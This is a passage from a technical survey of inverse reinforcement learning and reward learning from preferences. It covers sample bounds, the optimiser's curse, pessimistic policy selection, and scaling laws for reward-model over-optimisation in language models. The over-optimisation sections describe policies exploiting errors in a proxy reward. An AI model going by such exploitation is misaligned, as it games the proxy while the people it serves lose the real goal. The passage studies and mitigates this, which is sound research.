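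Zhao and colleagues stress that monotonicity is necessary for the guarantee. An estimate that is sometimes too high can still lead to a good policy. For example, rewards of 1.1, 0 and −1 still lead to the right choice. Without monotonicity, the same chain of inequalities still gives a regret of at most 2ε + ε′ if the estimated value of every policy is within ε of the truth. But a dataset of expert behaviour cannot show that the estimates are this accurate for policies that do things the expert never did.

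Their algorithm achieves monotonicity by subtracting from each estimated reward a margin that, with high probability, is larger than the error. This is a form of pessimism, or planning with a lower confidence bound. The margin is smaller for state-action pairs that appear more often in the data, so the estimate is close to the true reward for pairs the expert visits and very low elsewhere.

With full trajectories from the expert, the learner needs on the order of H³S log N/ε² trajectories, plus a term that grows only as 1/ε. Here N is the number of noticeably different choices of V, the arbitrary state function in the formula for the feasible set, that the learner must cover. Covering all of them makes log N about as large as S, which gives the S² in the table. A learner that needs to cover only a few avoids most of the extra factor of S.

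When the data come from some other policy and the expert only labels the actions, the bound becomes H⁴SC log N/ε². The coefficient C measures how much more often the policy of interest takes each action than the policy that generated the data. The bound again has an extra term in 1/ε, which is large if the expert takes some actions very rarely. An action that the expert takes once in a thousand visits to a state is as optimal as the usual one, but the learner needs about a thousand visits to find out. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H²SC min(S, A)/ε², so if there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds differ by at most a factor of H², apart from logarithms.

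Apart from log N, these rates resemble those for ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where the learner sees the rewards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder. This slightly understates the difficulty, because the guarantee applies separately to each feasible reward, and the learner does not know which one the expert has. If the learner picks the reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so the guarantee of low regret holds but is useless.

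### Two ways to fit an expert

Many users of inverse reinforcement learning only want to imitate the expert in the same environment, so they can ignore the ambiguity between feasible rewards. They care about how far the learner's distribution of trajectories is from the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this distance for maximum likelihood and for min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which picks the reward that minimises how far the demonstrations fall short of the best regularised value.

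Zeng and colleagues' rewriting of the likelihood showed that the two methods agree on average. On a finite sample they can differ. To find the difference, take a task with H steps and no discount, and let V_t(s) be the soft value, under θ, of being in state s at step t. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

β log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = r_θ(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − V_t(s_t).

The expectation covers all the states that might have come next, but the demonstration contains only the one that did. Define the luck at step t as the difference between the two:

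δ_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t].

For the luck of the starting state, let δ₀ = V₁(s₁) − J(θ), where J(θ) is the best regularised value under θ, averaged over starting states. Now replace each expectation in the first equation with V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − δ_t and add up the equations for all steps. The V_t from the second step on cancel, which leaves

−β Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = [J(θ) − Σ r_θ(s_t, a_t)] + Σ δ_t.

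The left side is β times the loss that maximum likelihood minimises, and the bracket is the min-max loss. The two differ by the total luck. Luck averages zero under any policy, so the population objectives are the same up to the factor β. If the starting state and the dynamics are not random, there is no luck, so the same is true of the empirical objectives. Otherwise the average luck in a finite sample is rarely zero, and it depends on θ.

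A small example shows how much this can matter. People can refuse a gamble and get nothing, or accept it and have an even chance of winning a prize. The prize has an unknown reward θ, whose true value is 1, and people follow the softmax rule with β = 1, so each accepts with probability 62%. Suppose 62 of 100 people accept and 35 of them win, when 31 wins would be expected. Maximum likelihood finds the θ at which 62% of people would accept, which is 0.98. The min-max method finds the θ at which 35% of people would win. This requires 70% to accept, so it estimates θ as 1.69. The estimate is too high because four of the wins came from luck, not from more people accepting. With exactly 31 winners, both methods would estimate 0.98.

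In large samples, the min-max method needs about 3.6 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy in this example. But the maximum likelihood fit can be harder to find when the dynamics are random. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, so a learner moving steadily downhill will reach the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with random dynamics in which the likelihood loss is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, so moving downhill may not lead to the best fit. They leave open whether any method for random dynamics is both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

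Behavioural cloning is equivalent to min-max inverse reinforcement learning with rewards of the form β log π(a | s). With these rewards, every state has a soft value of zero, so it doesn't matter which state the agent reaches, and there is no luck even when the dynamics are random.

### Why the error falls as 1/n

Earlier bounds on the excess risk of inverse reinforcement learning, including the one from Zeng and colleagues, shrink as 1/√n with n demonstrations. For rewards that are linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to 1/n for the min-max method. Making the error ten times smaller then takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many.

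The proof starts from the fact that, with linear rewards, the data enter the min-max loss in only one place:

L̂(θ) = J(θ) − ⟨θ, average feature total in the demonstrations⟩.

Sampling error therefore changes the loss only by adding a linear term, whose slope is the error in the average features. This error is of order 1/√n, and it moves the minimum of the loss by a distance of the same order. Because a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, moving a small distance away raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that distance, so the excess risk is of order 1/n. Older proofs bounded the sampling error of the loss itself, which is of order 1/√n, and did not use this flatness.

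The main technical step shows that the curvature of the loss changes by at most a factor of e within a certain distance of the minimum. The argument needs this bound because if the loss curved sharply at its minimum but flattened out nearby, a small tilt could move the minimum a long way.

Let θ₀ be the parameter that fits the population best, which is θ* if the model is well-specified, and let M be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ₀. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

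(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ₀) ≤ constant × [D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)].

Here B is the largest possible feature total, λ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and D is called the effective dimension. The excess KL divergence of the learned policy satisfies the same bound divided by β. If the model is misspecified, the learner approaches the closest fit at this rate, and the closest fit's divergence remains.

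Randomness in the dynamics raises the effective dimension, D. In a well-specified problem, D equals βd plus a term for this randomness, which is zero when the dynamics are deterministic. In the gamble, βd is 1 and D is 3.6. For deterministic dynamics and a large number of demonstrations n, the average KL divergence is about d/(2n), where d is the number of free parameters. The example with three responses has two free parameters, because only reward differences matter, so the divergence after 100 demonstrations is about 0.01.

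Likelihood and regularised regret use the KL divergence in opposite directions, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two divergences are within a constant factor of each other under the conditions of their theorem. In a well-specified problem, the regularised regret therefore also falls as 1/n.

The requirement that n be "large enough" can be demanding. The threshold grows as β and λ shrink, and both are small when the expert is close to optimal. With β = 0.1, the demonstrator in the three-response example gives the second response only about once in 22,000 times. Such an expert is easy to copy, but a few hundred demonstrations give a learner almost no information about how much worse the second response is. A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size, but its constants are larger.

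No estimator can do much better. Even if the learner knows that the true parameter lies in some tiny region, for large enough n that region contains a parameter for which the squared error, weighted by M, is at least cβd/n with probability at least one half. To prove this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour place at least 8^d candidate parameters in the region, so close together that a learner cannot reliably tell them apart from n demonstrations. The constant c is about 0.00014, so the bound shows the rate but not the actual number of demonstrations needed. The lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithms, only when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is well-specified.

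The proof needs linear rewards because only then do the data enter through a fixed list of averages. The features may come from a pre-trained network, as long as the learner keeps them fixed while fitting the reward. For maximum likelihood, the same paper gives a guarantee that does not need linear rewards but bounds a weaker distance. Under misspecification, this guarantee also depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and the closest fit assign to a trajectory, and that ratio can be infinite.

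### How behavioural cloning compares

In theory, inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to need fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning, even though it uses the dynamics as well as the expert's actions. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that behavioural cloning from n demonstrations also has an error of order 1/n when its policy class contains the expert and is not too large. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the expert and the learner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that this bound is of order d/n for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalisation. They obtain the same rate for inverse reinforcement learning when the reward has d features and the dynamics are deterministic.

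The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. In a large maze, a reward for reaching the exit quickly takes one or two features, whereas a policy that gives the correct turn at every junction may take thousands. If the expert follows a simple habit that no reward in the class can explain, cloning will do better.

Foster and colleagues also bounded the difference between the expert's value and the learner's, under any bounded reward. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

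√(σ² D²) + B D²,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, B is now the largest possible total reward, and σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the outcome. With D² of order 1/n, the first term falls as 1/√n and the second as 1/n. A deterministic expert has σ² = 0, so the slow term disappears.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the true reward belongs to the class that the learner searches. Two policies with the same average features have the same value under every reward that is linear in those features, so the learner can match the expert's value without matching the expert's distribution of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the remaining gap in value by a term of order 1/√n, plus β times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. The bound does not require the expert to be soft-optimal. If the learner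 shrinks β in proportion to 1/√n, the whole gap falls at that rate.

This matters most for long tasks with continuous actions. A cloned policy can make a small error, reach a state slightly outside the demonstrations, and make a larger error there. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that, in the worst case, these errors grow exponentially with the number of steps for a broad class of methods that ignore the dynamics. A learner that matches features by simulating its own policy can correct its errors because the simulation includes the states they lead to.

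### From errors in the policy to errors in the reward

Someone who wants the reward itself has to convert an estimate of the expert's policy into an estimate of r, and the conversion can amplify errors. Suppose the expert follows the softmax rule with a known β, the learner knows the dynamics, and some reference action a₀ has a reward of 0 in every state. Cao and colleagues' formula for the feasible rewards then fixes the state function:

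V(s) = −β log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

V(s) is the discounted sum of −β log π(a₀ | s) along the path of someone who always takes the reference action. If every estimated log-probability is wrong by up to ε, the error in V can reach βε/(1 − γ), and the error in a reward can reach 2βε/(1 − γ), or 20βε when γ = 0.9. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this kind of approach, estimating the action probabilities with a classifier and solving for the state function with repeated regressions.

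Taking logarithms makes errors especially large for rare actions. After 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of the log-probability is about 0.03 for an action that the expert takes half the time, and about 0.3 for one that the expert takes 1% of the time. If the reference action is rare, its error affects every reward. Errors in different states partly cancel in practice, so the factor of 20 is a worst case.

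Because of this amplification, an estimated reward should come with a confidence interval, which is a classical calculation for a linear reward. In large samples, the estimation error of the min-max method is approximately normal with covariance M⁻¹GM⁻¹/n, where G is the covariance of the feature totals in the demonstrations. In the three-response example with β = 1 and 1,000 demonstrations, the 95% interval is ±0.15 around the estimated gap between the first and second rewards, and ±0.22 around the estimated gap between the first and third. The formula remains valid if the model is misspecified, but the interval is then for the closest fit, so more data will narrow it around the wrong value.

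Neural networks and other flexible models need an extra step because training usually smooths their estimates. This causes a bias that may shrink more slowly than the width of the interval. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for the three responses are a mixture of 90% of the true probabilities and 10% of a uniform distribution. If someone knows that the second response has a reward of 0 and treats the classifier's probabilities as exact, they will estimate the demonstrator's average reward as 0.486 instead of the true 0.575. Collecting more demonstrations will not fix this error if the smoothing stays the same.

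Debiased inference corrects this by using the data a second time. The analyst calculates how sensitive the answer is to each estimated probability, multiplies each sensitivity by the difference between the observed frequency and the estimate, and adds the products to the original answer. With unlimited data for the correction, the answer in the example becomes 0.571, which reduces its error from 0.089 to 0.004. The remaining error depends on the square of the classifier's error. If the classifier's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its square shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the usual confidence interval is valid again. Hao and colleagues' coupled method for transferring rewards cancels first-order errors for a similar reason.

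With only three responses, the analyst could have used the observed frequencies from the start. The correction is useful when there are too many states to count actions in each one, because it needs only averages over the whole dataset. In a task with several steps, the correction must also account for how each error affects later states, so the analyst has to estimate how often the policy of interest visits each state compared with the demonstrators. If the policy often visits states that the demonstrators rarely visited, a few demonstrations get most of the weight and the interval is wide.

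## Why does optimising an estimated reward cost more than its average error suggests?

A learner that optimises an estimated reward often picks a policy whose value is overestimated, so the estimate can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. The usual confidence interval does not account for this selection, because it assumes that the policy was chosen before the analyst saw the data.

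### The regret inequality

Write V̂ for value under the estimated reward. The plug-in policy π̂ maximises V̂, as if the estimate were true. Its regret splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher estimated value than π̂. Therefore

Regret(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

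The regret is at most the underestimate of the best policy plus the overestimate of the chosen one.

As shown earlier, regret is at most 2ε when no policy's estimated value is wrong by more than ε. Suppose two responses are worth 1 and 0.81, and the learner estimates 0.9 and 0.91. Both errors are 0.1, but the greedy policy chooses the second response, so its regret is 0.19, close to the limit of 0.2. In a task with discount factor γ, where every reward may be wrong by up to ε, the limit becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9.

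A reward learner rarely has such a guarantee for every policy, because the fitting criterion averages errors over the data. In the three-response example, suppose the learner estimates the rewards for A and B correctly but gives C a reward of 1.1 instead of −1. If C makes up one in 10,000 of the responses in the data, the average error is 0.0002. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, is only 0.021. But the greedy policy always chooses C and has a regret of 2.

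The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects these numbers. If D(a) is the share of action a in the data, then for any policy π in a one-step problem

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √C(π) × root-mean-square error, where C(π) = Σ π(a)²/D(a).

The coverage coefficient C(π) is 1 for a policy that matches the data distribution and 10,000 for a policy that always gives C. The bound for the second policy is 100 × 0.021 = 2.1, which is exactly how much the learner overestimates C.

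Lee and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for learned rewards. Their bound for the greedy policy depends on how well the data cover every action that some reward in the learner's class would rank first. These actions may include many that the best policy never takes.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if every policy's estimated reward is right on average, the estimate for the chosen policy tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The largest of the ten errors is about 1.54s on average, so the chosen option is overestimated by that amount. With three options the figure is 0.85s, and with 1,000 it is 3.24s. A policy learner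 chooses from far more than 1,000 policies, although many of them share the same errors, which weakens the effect.

A learner can overestimate its chosen option (disappointment) without having passed up a better one (regret). If all ten options are equally good, choosing any of them causes no regret, unless the inflated estimate persuades someone to abandon a better existing policy. When the options differ, the errors can also lead to the wrong choice. If the learner estimates the rewards of A, B and C (1, 0 and −1) with a standard error of 1, it chooses A 73% of the time. On average it overestimates its choice by 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who had first reported 0.22 because of a simulation error. The expected regret is 0.32. It cannot exceed the expected disappointment, because the estimate of A is right on average, so the first bracket of the regret inequality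 averages zero.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the options. If the prior is right, the adjusted value of the chosen option is right on average. When all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, this corrects the forecast without changing the choice, but it can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.99. An estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.3, so the first option becomes the better choice.

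### When one comparison decides the policy

Reward estimates learned from comparisons often differ greatly in how noisy they are. Suppose raters compare A with B many times but B with C only once, and C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, its estimated reward has no upper limit, so the plug-in policy chooses C, with a regret of 2. If B wins, C's estimate falls without limit, and the policy chooses A as long as the data rank A above B. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

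A large error on a rarely compared pair barely raises the average error. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, and C appears in only one, which it wins against B. The learner predicts that C will always beat B, which overestimates C's chance of winning by 73 percentage points. Because this pair is only one of the 1,000 comparisons, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the average error.

Limiting the size of the parameters does not solve the problem. The true parameters (1, 0, −1) have length √2, so √2 is the tightest limit that still allows them. Suppose the learner considers only parameters that sum to zero and have length at most √2. If A beats B at the true rate in a large sample and C wins its comparison, the estimate approaches (0, −1, 1), which still ranks C first.

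The same thing happens when the learner observes noisy rewards directly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two options worth 1 and 0, whose observed rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The data contain many observations of the better option and one of the worse. The worse option has about a 16% chance of having the higher average, no matter how many times the learner observes the better one.

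This is sampling error, but the relevant amount of data is the number of comparisons that involve C, not the total. If raters compared B with C ten times and the learner already knew the gap between A and B, the expected regret from choosing C would be only about 0.001. If one comparison in 1,000 involves C, getting ten that do takes about 10,000 comparisons. If none does, the problem is instead that C's reward is not identifiable.

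### Choosing by a lower bound

The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for linear rewards makes this precise. Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. If the data determine the reward differences, then with probability at least 1 − δ

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ (c/κ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where c is a constant. If rewards lie between −R and R, their proof gives 1/κ = 2 + exp(2R) + exp(−2R). This factor is 9.5 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5, because a comparison that one side almost always wins reveals little about the size of the gap.

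If only m of the n comparisons test a given reward difference, the bound on the error in that difference shrinks as 1/√m, not 1/√n, so if m stays at 1 as n grows, the bound does not shrink.

In the four-response problem, where the greedy policy fails, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
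| W | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare W with X in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and X with Y in the other. When X beats Y, which happens with probability 0.27, the learner nearly always estimates a positive weight for the first feature. It therefore ranks W above Z and X above Y, and chooses W or X, with a regret of at least 1. The written proof covers only n above 500. In simulations with n from 10 to 500, the estimation error fell as n grew, but the greedy policy still did badly.

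Their remedy is pessimism. The learner collects all the parameters that lie within the error bound of its estimate, finds each policy's lowest value under any of them, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. If θ* is in the set, the learner never overestimates a policy, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. Only the underestimate of the best policy remains in the regret inequality, which gives

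Regret ≤ (2c/κ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(s, π*(s))] − v)‖.

The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The learner may choose any reference vector v, since subtracting the same vector from every response's features leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of v matters because comparisons reveal only reward differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

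In the four-response example, the last factor is close to 1 even though raters never saw Z. Z differs from Y in the same way that W differs from X, and the raters compared W with X many times. The pessimistic policy's regret therefore falls as 1/√n. This argument requires the reward to be linear in the features. If the second feature were good in one response and bad in another, comparing W with X would not show whether Z was better than Y.

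Pessimism also fixes the example with A, B and C. If A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons with B, the 95% lower confidence bound on its advantage over B is about 0.88. C has won its only comparison with B, so its lower bound is −2.94, because a response that much worse than B would still win one comparison in 20. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses A. It would switch to C only if C had won its first nine comparisons with B.

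No method can improve on this rate in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the last factor can be as large as Λ, every method has regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, once n is large enough. In the hard problems they use to prove this, the best response to each prompt is one of two, and raters have rarely seen one of them.

The same reasoning works when people care about more than the average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and subtracts a margin from a measure of risk. The resulting regret bound depends only on the estimation error for the best policy.

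### Two ways to be pessimistic

The procedure above evaluates each policy under its own worst case. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) contrasts this with value-centric pessimism, which many methods for sequential tasks use. A value-centric learner picks the possibility with the lowest optimal value and follows the policy that is optimal for it.

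Suppose the data leave two possibilities. In the first, going left is worth 0.50 and going right 0.49. In the second, going left is worth 0 and going right 1. The value-centric learner picks the first possibility, because the best achievable reward there is 0.50 rather than 1, and goes left. If the second possibility is true, its regret is 1. A learner that compares the worst case for each action goes right, and its regret is at most 0.01.

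A learner that compares policies by their worst cases must be able to evaluate suboptimal policies. Data about Q, the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, may not be enough for this. Zhu and colleagues face this problem when raters use Q to compare single actions in a longer task. They note that good coverage is enough for the greedy policy to do well in this setting, but that adding pessimism can be hard when coverage is poor.

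### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

Large neural networks make the confidence set hard to compute. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that in tasks with several steps, the learner would also have to find the best policy against every reward and dynamics model in the set. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a KL penalty instead. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which they argue keeps it within the range of the training data. However, the penalty does not measure uncertainty, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that it can fail when the reward estimate has occasional extreme errors.

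The reference policy may also differ from the source of the data. Developers often train a small model on comparisons of responses generated by larger commercial models, and they cannot find out how likely those models were to generate each response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a form of pessimism that does not need these probabilities.

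PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and fits a policy to each, using a version of direct preference optimisation that makes the estimated reward gaps slightly smaller than usual, especially for pairs with few comparisons. Each policy implies a reward for every response, and PEPO uses the lowest reward that any policy implies for that response. The final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it, apart from a correction that puts the implied rewards on a common scale.

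For example, suppose one policy was trained on data that included C's lucky win and gives A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%, while another gives them with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The lower of the two probabilities is 10% for A, 5% for B and 5% for C. These become 50%, 25% and 25% when rescaled to add up to 100%. Averaging the two policies would have given C 45% of the time.

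A language model has too many possible responses to add up these probabilities. PEPO can instead draw a response from one of the policies and keep it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy assigns it, divided by the probability assigned by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it takes five draws on average to keep a response. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could use long delays as a sign that it should decline to answer.

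Their guarantee covers a finite number of prompts and responses. The regularised regret is at most of order

√(C(π*) e^R |X| |A|² log(1/δ) / n),

apart from logarithms and powers of R, where rewards lie between 0 and R, and there are |X| prompts and |A| responses. C(π*) is the coverage coefficient from the regret inequality, averaged over prompts. For ordinary direct preference optimisation, the corresponding bound uses the largest coefficient of any policy. If A makes up half the responses in the data and C one in 2,000, the coefficient is 2 for always giving A and 2,000 for always giving C.

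Barla and colleagues trained several language models on a dataset with responses from many other models, including GPT-4. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's responses beat those of the starting model 76.1% of the time on a standard set of instructions. Two earlier pessimistic methods, which assume more knowledge of where the data came from, won 70.7% and 69.7% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. Each result comes from the method's best point in training, so the optimiser's curse probably inflates all of them a little.

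The theory only partly explains these results. With one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem's guarantee requires 19 policies, but the experiments worked best with two or three. The factor |X||A|² makes the bound useless for language models because they have an astronomical number of possible responses. Barla and colleagues regard the most important open question as whether a guarantee can cover more general policy classes, still without knowledge of the data distribution. Their method produces a way of sampling responses rather than a single trained model, so it suits only the last stage of training.

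*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) takes another approach, using a separate calibration sample to set the amount of pessimism.

### Choosing a policy that can pass a test

Someone who wants to replace an existing policy may also have to show that the new one is better. Testing the new policy on fresh data removes the bias in its estimated value but does not improve the policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) therefore presents a method that takes the later test into account when choosing the policy.

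In their setting, a known random policy assigned treatments to N people. The analyst estimates the improvement from a new policy as

τ̂ = (1/N) Σ Y(W − 1),

where Y is a person's outcome and W is the probability of that person's actual treatment under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. The z-score is τ̂ divided by its standard error. A policy that differs greatly from the old one gives some people large weights, which makes the estimate noisier.

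Suppose the old policy treated each of 1,000 people with probability one half. Treatment raises everyone's average outcome from 0 to 1, but outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 for half the people and 50 for the other half. Treating everyone would improve the average outcome by 0.5, with an expected z-score of 0.44. Treating everyone in the first half and keeping the old policy for the second would improve it by only 0.25, but the expected z-score would be 2.2. The chance of passing the usual threshold of 1.96 would rise from about 6% to 60%.

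Bastani and colleagues derive the full set of best compromises between expected improvement and expected z-score. The policy with the highest z-score makes small changes to the old one. The policies between it and the one with the highest expected improvement usually assign treatments at random with adjusted probabilities. In unusual cases, the z-score of the policy with the highest expected improvement falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

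The derivation treats the mean and variance of each person's outcome under each treatment as known. In practice, a model trained on earlier data has to predict them, and its errors can still lead to a poor policy. The test on fresh data makes it less likely that anyone adopts a poor policy.

### What pessimism cannot repair

Pessimism does not help a learner find good options that the data barely cover. Suppose the true reward of C is 3 instead of −1, and raters still compare it with B only once. C wins with probability 95%, so the plug-in policy usually gives C and has an expected regret of about 0.09. The pessimistic policy gives A whichever option wins, so its regret is 2. The guarantee allows this because it is weak when the data cover the best policy poorly. Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner should do almost as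 well as the best policy that the data do cover well, which here is to give A.

The same limit applies to other methods that use only existing data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of every estimator that relies on comparisons of responses from a fixed policy. The bound depends on how well that policy covers the target.

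If the learner can collect new data, the usual strategy is optimism rather than pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an optimistic learner tries uncertain actions and so finds out how good they are. Without new data, it would keep choosing these actions even if they were bad, because it would never find out. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pair of responses whose difference the existing data cover least, which in the example would be a pair that includes C.

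A confidence bound also accounts only for sampling error. In the earlier vote, the minority lost far more from A than the majority gained. A pessimistic learner would still give everyone A, because with enough votes the lower bound on A's share of the votes is above one half.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, separate the two kinds of error for a learner that cannot observe everything relevant, such as what a user is trying to do. The learner infers these hidden facts with an approximate model, then fits a reward to comparisons. One term in their bound shrinks as raters make more comparisons. The other comes from errors in the model of the hidden facts and shrinks only if that model improves. They assume that the hidden state changes randomly enough for old errors to fade. In their bound, the errors from successive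 steps can add up to 1/(1 − α) times the error from one step, which is twice the error for α = 0.5 and ten times for α = 0.9.

For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, as in neural networks, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound that includes a term that does not shrink with more data. They leave open whether a better bound exists. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) constructs a problem in which strong enough pessimism makes a neural network choose badly, with high probability, in at least one state outside its training data. The possible loss is proportional to the reward at stake.

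A pessimistic objective can also be hard to optimise. In experiments with large numbers of actions, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared four kinds of pessimism with a method called cLPI, and none did better than cLPI at any penalty strength. One common penalty pulls the policy's parameters towards those of the policy that collected the data, but this penalty makes the objective easy to optimise only when it is strong enough to outweigh the estimated reward.

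## How hard should a policy be optimised for a given amount of preference data?

Developers of language models rarely compute a lower bound on the reward of every possible response. They more often keep the policy near its reference by using a KL penalty or stopping training early. A policy that stays too near fails to use much of the information in the comparisons, and one that moves too far exploits errors in the estimated reward. The best distance depends on how much data the learner had.

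### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a simulation, because human judgements would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, replaced the human raters, and its score counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised language models against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

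Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward closely followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and is back to zero at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward.

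Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but they found no similarly clean law for the amount of data. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

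A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a distance that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

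### A ceiling set by the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law that includes the amount of data. They imagine a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. Raters compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The learner then picks a suitable response, keeping its average KL divergence from a base policy to at most K. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards. The learner's expected gain over it is at most

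σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the Gibbs formula. No policy's regularised value exceeds β log Z, and for normally distributed rewards β log Z is on average at most the mean reward plus σ²/(2β). So for every β > 0,

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β).

The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The learner therefore cannot do better than someone who knows the exact rewards of the compared responses and takes the best suitable one, or falls back on the base policy if all of them are below average. Call this person's gain G. For any t > 0, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(reward − mean)) over the suitable compared responses. The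 expected value of that total is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the previous bound with t = 1/β and log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

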